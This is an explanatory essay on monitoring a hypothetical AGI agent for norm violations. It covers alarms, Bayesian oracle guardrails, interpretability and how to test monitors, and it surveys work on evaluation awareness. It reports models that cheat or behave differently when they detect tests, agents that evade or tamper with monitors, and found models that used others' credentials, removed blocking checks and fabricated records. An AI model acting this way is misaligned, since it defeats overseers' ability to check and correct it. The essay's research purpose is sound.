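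Another of Byrnes's signs is a prediction error that keeps switching between positive and negative, which he compares to feeling torn. While the agent considers a plan and receives no reward, the prediction error (with γ = 1) is just the change in value from one thought to the next. Suppose the value is 0.80 when the agent thinks about the better solar cell, 0.30 when it thinks about the rival's reaction, then 0.75 and 0.25 when it returns to each. The errors are −0.50, +0.45 and −0.50. A program can count these reversals and ignore the tiny ones that occur in any train of thought. But an agent that thinks of the download only as checking the company's measurements never considers the rival's reaction, so it produces no reversals.

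Finally, the agent's world-model may settle into a state to which it assigns a very low probability, P. The program can measure this as surprise, −log₂ P. Any detailed thought is improbable, so the program has to compare a thought's surprise with that of similar thoughts. If ordinary plans average 40 bits of surprise with a standard deviation of 5, a laptop plan at 65 bits stands out clearly.

But surprise is an imperfect guide to reliability. A vague thought is always at least as probable as a more detailed version of it, so "get better data" might not set off the alarm even if the agent has the laptop in mind. A truly new design for a solar cell, which is what the company is paying for, would set it off. And an agent that has thought about the laptop for months may no longer find the idea surprising, even though no reviewer has ever labelled a plan like it.

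### When the whole ensemble is wrong

An ensemble can reveal only those errors on which its members differ. Write the reading of member i as

mᵢ = N + b + eᵢ

where N is the right answer, b is an error that all members share and eᵢ is a member's own error. The spread of the readings depends only on the eᵢ. Adding members makes the average of the eᵢ smaller but leaves b as it was.

Read-outs can share a large error without any bad luck. Suppose the network represents the file-sharing service seven times as strongly as the rival's data, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 7 for the violations in training. Since updates are proportional to activity, w₂ grows seven times as fast as w₁. Read-outs that start with both weights near zero end up near w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.14, which fits the labels because 0.02 + 7 × 0.14 = 1. Even if the company trained a hundred of these read-outs, they would all give a reading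 of about 2% for the laptop plan.

Variety in design may not be enough to prevent this, since a different type of network didn't remove KataGo's weakness against ring attacks. Mistakes in the labels also end up in b. If the reviewers never look at contractors' files, every member learns that plans involving contractors are safe, so an ensemble can't reveal the label gap. Comparing the norm read-out with read-outs trained on other people's labels is more likely to reveal it. For example, a read-out trained on actual complaints to predict whether outsiders will complain might give a different result from the norm read-out about the contractor.

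If an alarm blocks plans, the agent's search also selects for plans that don't trigger it. The plans that survive will tend to be those that the read-out gets wrong and the alarm fails to flag.

### Refusing when in doubt

The simplest response to an alarm is to give the thought a low verdict automatically, so that the agent drops it. Byrnes calls this conservatism, and its drawback is paralysis. If a project takes 50 steps and the alarm goes off independently on 5% of harmless steps, the agent will finish only about 8% of harmless projects without an interruption. If the false alarm rate is 1%, it will finish about 61%.

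Byrnes doesn't think it's dangerous for an agent to freeze sometimes, unless it is doing something that can't safely be interrupted, such as flying an aeroplane in an emergency. The agent could still invent things, including safer successors. He worries more about an agent that freezes all the time, because its developers would turn down the caution bit by bit until it did something useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough to keep it safe.

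### Asking a person

Alternatively, programmers could decide the doubtful cases. The alarm could stop the agent and print out its internal activity, and the programmers could work out what it was thinking and assign a value to the thought. This would be easy with an image classifier, because a person can look at the puzzling picture. But an AGI's plan may consist of concepts that nobody else has, and Byrnes doubts that developers will have the speed, staff or tools to keep up with the alarms.

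An agent that wanted to ask could do much better, because it could use all its intelligence to explain itself. But its wish to ask would be a learned motive like any other, and would have to hold up in unfamiliar cases, such as when the supervisor is drunk or when a leading question would get a quick yes. Paul Christiano has argued that an agent that wants to be helpful will also want to correct its own remaining flaws, so roughly good motives improve by themselves. Byrnes leans towards pessimism. If the agent's idea of what people want has drifted, its corrections will follow the drifted idea.

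Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out what asking could achieve under ideal conditions. Their agent considers a large set of possible world-models and uses Bayes' rule to update how probable each one is. It takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level β, and then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

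π = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν^π

Here M_β is the set of models it has taken, and V_ν^π is the value of policy π if model ν is true. Suppose the solar-cell agent has four models:

| What the model predicts | Weight | Value of using the rival's data | Value of repeating the company's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has agreed to share | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The rival won't object | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
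| The rival will sue | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The scandal will close the company | 0.03 | 0 | 0.40 |

With β = 0.80, the agent considers the first two models, and the worst case for using the data is 0.80, so it uses them. With β = 0.95, it also considers the lawsuit. The worst case for using the data then falls to 0.10, compared with 0.45 for repeating the tests, so it chooses to repeat them.

Such a pessimistic agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, each in proportion to its current probability, and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. For example, if the agent's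 worst-case value is 0.45, the margin is 0.10 and the value of following the mentor is 0.70, the agent defers because 0.70 is more than 0.55.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event within a chosen class of complexity, designers can set β high enough that the agent will never be the first to cause it, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, even if they can't describe the event.

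An example shows why. One possible world-model matches reality exactly until someone uses a rival's data, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until that happens, no observation can count against this model, so it keeps some weight. If β is high enough to include it, the worst case for using the data is terrible, so the agent avoids using it.

The theorem doesn't need a reviewer to label anything, so it avoids the label gap for unprecedented violations. It does require a mentor who never commits such violations, because an event the mentor has caused is no longer unprecedented. This may be more reasonable than asking someone to approve plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never stumble into it.

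The theorem requires that the true environment be among the agent's models and the mentor's real policy among its guesses. A set of models broad enough for us to safely assume the first condition is far too large to compute with. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the guarantees, but they haven't shown that any does. The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually match the mentor, but it establishes little else about how useful the agent will be when β is set to rule out every event the designers would fear.

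### Extending the concept

Neither refusing nor asking changes the norm read-out's concept of a violation. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, proposes concept extrapolation, in which the agent extends its concepts to new cases as it meets them. Faced with the laptop, the agent would notice that its training fits both "violations involve a rival's data" and "violations involve the file-sharing service", and would work out which version people would endorse.

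In a test of this approach, the CoinRun agent came to pursue the coin after further learning without reward information, which shows that an agent can sometimes use unlabelled experience to choose between two readings of its goal. But a coin and a wall are separate objects on a screen, and the researchers knew which one was the intended goal. With norms, there may be no right answer. Byrnes asks whether you are being helpful if you talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. That fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest, so more data about how people use the word wouldn't settle the question. He gives research on this problem his highest priority rating and says he has no great ideas for solving it.

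### A judge outside the agent

The company could instead use a separate system to judge the agent's plans, but separation alone wouldn't make that system trustworthy. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions, and models it as an agent that maximises reward and wants to escape. Such an oracle could trick or persuade the people who consult it. One of the paper's two designs restricts it to a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. Limiting the separate system to "allow" and "halt" would leave it little room for persuasion, but it could still answer "allow" to a harmful plan.

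*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a judge that has no goal and only estimates probabilities. It considers many theories of the world, updates their probabilities from data, and estimates how likely an action is to cause harm under each one. The paper compares this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could be wrong, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee is never lower than the correct one.

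Since some members are much less plausible than others, the oracle consults only a set I_α. It goes down the list of theories from most to least probable, and a theory qualifies if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all those above it. Let τ* be the true theory, D the data, x the proposed action and H = 1 the event that harm occurs. If α is less than δ times the probability that τ* had before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

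P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ max_{τ ∈ I_α} P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

at every moment and for every action. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 0.01 and the company accepts δ = 0.05. Then α must be below 0.0005, say 0.0004. Four theories now have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and they put the chance that the laptop plan does harm at 2%, 5%, 60% and 100%. The last theory is too improbable to qualify, so the bound is 60% and the company halts the plan. The weighted average of all four is only 2.9%, which would have passed a 5% threshold.

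In principle, this solves the problem of an ensemble that is confidently wrong. The hundred read-outs agreed because training led them all to the same answer. The oracle is supposed to consider every plausible theory that fits the data, including theories that training would not have produced.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data sampled independently from a fixed distribution. With enough data, it's sufficient to check the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. They consider this assumption about the data unrealistic, and the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

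They tested both bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. An agent could pull an arm up to 25 times, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but also ruled out almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. Values in between gave results similar to the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

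With 1,024 equally likely theories at the start, a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail presumably forbids nearly everything. The per-action threshold also matters. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when that threshold was a 10% risk per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

For the monitor, the bound deals with the prediction gap only if the true theory is on the list and the oracle calculates the probabilities correctly. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate them, so the gap would reappear as the network's estimation error. Bengio and colleagues count this as an open problem, along with the danger that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimate.

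Their treatment of the label gap is more original. On one theory, H = 1 when harm has occurred; on another, H = 1 when someone records that it has. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the data equally well, so the evidence can't favour either. If α is small enough, the oracle therefore uses both. When the agent considers switching off the program that checks the network log, the theory about records may predict no harm, but the theory about actual harm can predict a lot, and the oracle uses the higher estimate. It could therefore stop the first attempt at tampering without having seen one before.

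That protection against future tampering can disappear once reviewers have made ordinary mistakes. Suppose the two theories start out equally probable and the reviewers then overlook three clear violations. The theory about actual harm gave each omission a probability of 5%, and the theory about records gave it 90%. The first theory's probability relative to the second falls to (0.05/0.90)³, or about 0.00017. This is below α = 0.0004, so the oracle stops using the first theory. The bound then covers the probability of recorded harm, which is the label gap again.

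### Setting values by hand

The remaining option needs no labelled violations. If researchers could find the concept of a rival's unpublished data in the agent's world-model, they could set its value themselves. In the simple read-out, they would set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0, and the laptop plan would get a reading of 1 even though no one had ever been caught copying files from a laptop. They could also give the concept a strongly negative value in the agent, so that it would avoid such plans.

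Byrnes favours this idea but lists several unsolved problems. Early in its training, an agent won't yet have the concepts that designers want to mark. Later, those concepts may change or fail to fit new cases. The agent's own intentions could be especially hard to find. Researchers can show it a labelled video in which Alice deceives Bob and see which units respond, but those units may represent deception by anyone. Designers want the agent to dislike being deceptive itself. If it Instead dislikes all deception, it might try to stop people from deceiving each other, which Byrnes would consider a reason to shut it down at once.

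*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* raises objections to relying on interpretability that also apply here. The concepts are too numerous and keep changing, and pausing to check them gives careless competitors an advantage. Some of what an agent learns may also be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic.

The best reply is that a monitor doesn't need a complete map. The solar-cell company only has to find the concepts that matter for norms, and it can detect a bribe without understanding charm. Byrnes thinks it possible that an AGI could have ten million Thought Assessors for about 1% more computation, although he says he doesn't know. They would run while the agent worked, so the company wouldn't have to pause it for every check. This largely answers the objections about number and competition, but not the one about continual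 change. When a concept splits in two, someone or something has to notice and mark both halves. Byrnes accepts interpretability as one component of a plan, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a plan can rely on it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful about the larger goal, which he compares to a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He says recent breakthroughs have convinced him that the field has a real chance of success, though he admits that AI is ahead of the tools for understanding it.

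*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that by 2024 and 2025 different teams had mapped the same language model and got different results, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any text that was vaguely religious or awe-inspiring. A feature labelled "rival's unpublished data" might respond to anything confidential. If the company gave that feature a strongly negative value, the agent could start refusing to open the company's own files.

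## What evidence would justify relying on the monitor for a very capable system?

The company can check a norm read-out, or an alarm attached to it, against what the reviewers later find. But the reviewers label a plan only after the agent has carried it out, and the plans that matter most can't safely be tested this way. Suppose the solar-cell agent proposes to take over the controls of a regional power grid for a week to see how its cells perform, with a norm reading of 2%. If the company refuses, the reviewers never label the plan, and if it agrees and the reading is wrong, they find out too late to prevent the harm.

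*What Values May an AI Learn?* bases its argument about the distributional leap on this gap between the situations developers can test and those where an AI could take over. Because the critic learns to predict reward, the agent will earn plenty of it in situations like those in training, whatever else the critic has come to value. Once the agent can take over, it has many more options, and the one its critic ranks highest may be very strange. The post's example is a hypothetical chatbot that fills the universe with text-like exchanges that vaguely resemble people solving problems together. A footnote adds that an agent could pass up its first chance to take over and still become dangerous later, if its good values broke down at some higher level of intelligence.

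Relying on the monitor for a very capable system would be less of a leap if the company could build up to it in smaller steps. For example, reviewers can label a case where an agent escapes an isolated test environment to fetch a lost file, which is a small version of an act that could be catastrophic on a larger scale. That label is useful evidence if the monitor's read-out classifies both escapes as the same kind of act, but the company can't confirm this in advance.

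### What 3,000 clean trials can establish

Suppose the company stages 3,000 norm-breaking plans that it can test safely, and the monitor catches every one. If the monitor really misses a share p of such plans and the trials are independent, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − p)^3000. That probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than about 0.1%. For n clean trials, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

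Real trials are seldom independent. If the 3,000 plans are 30 versions of each of 100 ideas, and the monitor catches either every version of an idea or none, the company has in effect run 100 trials and the bound is 3%. The bound also applies only to the average over the mix of plans in the test. If plans to tamper with the monitor turn up once in 10,000 draws, there is a 74% chance that the test contained none, and the monitor could miss every such plan.

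The requirement is much stricter if the agent can search through many plans. Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance that an agent with 1,000 norm-breaking plans gets one past the monitor. The miss rate then has to be about 0.001%, and establishing that would take 300,000 trials without a miss. Even this calculation assumes that the agent's plans resemble random draws from the test, as did the earlier example in which a 1% miss rate became a 63% risk.

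A good planner searches for plans rather than drawing them at random, so random trials provide almost no information about whether it will find one that the monitor misjudges. Suppose there are a trillion possible norm-breaking plans and the monitor misjudges one in a billion. Three million random trials would almost certainly find no errors, yet there would be 1,000 misjudged plans. The agent needs only one of them, and whether it finds one depends on where its search leads.

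The company can still get some statistical evidence by having an agent search as hard as it can for a norm-breaking plan that the monitor passes, and counting each whole search as one trial. If 3,000 independent searches all fail, the chance that a search of that kind and strength succeeds is at most about 0.1%. A stronger searcher would need a new test. In experiments by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo learned to beat its earlier opponents, but a newly trained opponent still beat it in most games.

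### When the agent recognises the test

Staged plans are informative only if the agent treats them as it would treat real ones. The norm read-out scores the agent's thoughts, and an agent that recognises the test may think of the plan as "using a rival's data in a simulation". That thought could correctly get a reading of 2%, since nobody owns the data and nobody is harmed. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

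Models often mention in their reasoning that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from 2025. Apollo Research observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a more recent study in which OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real programming work. In their written reasoning, the models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

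Models can also recognise tests that they don't comment on. Li and colleagues gave transcripts of tests and of real use to 12 models and asked them to identify the tests. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. This measures what models can detect when asked, so it may overstate how often they distinguish tests from real use unprompted.

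OpenAI found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better. The test measured whether six models respected warnings, and all six did worse in it than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they guessed what the test measured, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result suggests that what a model thinks is being tested can affect its behaviour more than whether it notices the test.

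Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the effect people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

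Anthropic also looks for signs inside its models that they know they are being tested, and cheema (2026) reports figures from its audits of Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model had recognised a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell how to correct the company's safety results.

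Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller than these rates imply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage about an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful requests, became modestly more common, and other effects were limited. Even this increase is ambiguous, because a model may use its suspicion of a test to recognise misuse, in which case suppressing it also impairs the model's judgement.

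The solar-cell company could run the same comparison on its read-out. If the readings for staged thefts stay the same when the agent no longer represents them as staged, the agent's awareness of tests matters much less.

### Results that would raise or lower trust

Further clean trials of the ordinary kind would add little. The table lists evidence that would bear more directly on a very capable agent.

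| Evidence | Would raise trust | Would lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for plans that a strong search selected | Of the plans with a 2% reading, about 2 in 100 are violations, however long the search. | The share of violations rises as the search gets longer. |
| Interventions on a read-out that counts in the agent's decisions | Raising the reading makes the agent drop the plan and changes nothing else. | The agent keeps the plan, or becomes worse at everything. |
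| Blind audits of wrong objectives that nobody planted | Inspectors identify the objective and clear the sound models. | Inspectors succeed only with planted objectives, or accuse sound models too. |
| Several methods with different weaknesses | Each method catches most bad plans, and few escape all of them. | The methods miss the same plans. |
| A series of increasingly capable agents | The miss rate stays level or falls. | The miss rate rises, or the monitor needs a redesign for each agent. |
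| A theory of how learned values generalise | It predicts surprising failures before anyone observes them. | It explains failures only afterwards. |

In the search test, the trend as the search grows matters more than any single figure. Suppose the agent picks the plan with the lowest reading from 10, then 100, then 10,000 candidates, and experts with plenty of time determine which of the chosen plans break a norm. If the readings are all about 2% but the true rates are 2%, 5% and 15%, the company should expect a larger gap for an agent that searches through millions. The test depends on the experts being right, so it can't cover plans that would fool them.

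Changing a signal inside a model can alter what the model does even if reading that signal would be a poor way to monitor it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for evaluation awareness in six open models. It distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, but its readings hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction could produce, though the models mentioned tests so rarely that a high correlation would have been hard to get. Adding activity along the probe's direction could still increase how much the four steered models talked about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. The company would therefore need to check separately that its read-out predicts violations and that changing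 the underlying signal affects the agent's choices.

Audits of unplanned objectives need models that went wrong without anyone intending it, and developers are starting to find candidates. Infobae describes how OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for failures. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. In a separate case inside OpenAI, an agent switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notices. OpenAI could mix such models with sound ones and give them all to inspectors who haven't heard about the incidents. Someone would still have to work out which objective, if any, lay behind each act. The agent that switched off the alerts may only have misread an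 instruction, and a norm read-out might have given its plan a low reading for the same reason.

Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they tend to miss the same bad plans. Suppose a probe and a program that reads the agent's written reasoning each miss 10% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad plans get past both. But if 8% get past both, adding the second method lowers the miss rate only from 10% to 8%. The company can measure this overlap only on bad plans that it discovered some other way.

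Instruments also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions for measuring evaluation awareness suited some models and not others, and understated the AUC by as much as 0.08. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Patterns in model behavior can be short-lived too. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice published a post about models that keep cheating when it's obvious they are being tested.

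Heidari and colleagues found more stability within a single model family. In two Olmo models, the probe's direction changed substantially between the base model and its first round of further training, but hardly at all in later rounds. A company might reasonably reuse a probe across late updates to one agent, but this finding doesn't show that the probe would work on a much more capable successor.

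A theory could in principle justify relying on the monitor after the distributional leap, because it wouldn't need labels from after the leap. *What Values May an AI Learn?* warns about theories that merely sound natural. Some biologists once believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid overpopulating their habitat. Michael J. Wade later created the conditions for this in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting groups of insects with low numbers. The adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than breeding less. Someone who expects an agent to satisfy its norm read-out by respecting norms could be making the same mistake.

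A useful theory would make risky predictions about small agents first, and keep being right as agents become more capable. For example, it should have predicted, before training, that the maze agent would go for the colour when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Developers could also use such a theory to decide when to stop training the critic. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests teaching an agent good values early and then stopping the critic's training before it comes to value reward itself, which requires knowing what the critic will learn and when. Byrnes is working on this problem for brain-like AI. In *My AGI safety research*, he writes that people will depend on an AGI's motives once they can no longer control it, and that the techniques for making those motives good have yet to be invented.

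### What a clean reading is worth

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence interpretability can supply. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive and seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's nearer goal is to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He thinks behaviour alone is a poor guide to deceit, and compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but is unreliable.

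His own figures give reason for caution about present scans. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the search had covered about 3% of them at most. Failing to find a feature for deceiving auditors in such a small sample would be very weak evidence that the model lacks one, though finding one would be strong evidence that it exists. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, several years before the scan would be ready on his longer estimate. He describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and doesn't claim that interpretability will be ready in time.

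Amodei would scan an AI, treat it and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient. This cycle could also select for faults that the scan can't detect, like the debugging loop Byrnes describes. The company would have to keep at least one method out of the cycle and use it only for the final check.

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda once hoped to understand models deeply enough to know what they were thinking, but now sees no path to doing so reliably. In the interview, Nanda calls himself a big convert to probes, which he describes as simple and boring but effective. He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

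Nanda (2025) describes his team's change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December talk, and argues for projects that researchers can validate on today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. In that work, interpretability makes a behavioural test more realistic, so researchers don't have to judge the model by interpretability alone.

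Byrnes sets an even higher standard for a very capable agent. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, from early 2026, describes tools good enough to detect any problematic thought, which Byrnes considers a long shot. He agrees with Yudkowsky that training language models against today's interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea. He still defends research on this kind of training for a brain-like agent, whose world-model the reward doesn't directly change.

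Byrnes qualified this in a note added in February 2026, conceding that if the agent happened to try a deceptive plan that the alarm misses, the reward would make that plan more common. He calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed" and is open to the possibility that it isn't viable.

In practice, these views imply different miss rates. Suppose again that the company puts the chance of a wrong objective at 10%, and that there are no false alarms. If the scan Amodei hopes for missed 1% of wrong objectives, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.1%. A useful but limited probe of the kind Nanda favours might miss 40%, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 4%. If the agent had learned to evade the monitor, as Byrnes fears, the monitor might miss 90%, and a clean result would leave the chance at about 9%. These miss rates are only illustrative. To measure the real rates, the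 company would need to run the tests in the table on agents close to the one it wants to release.
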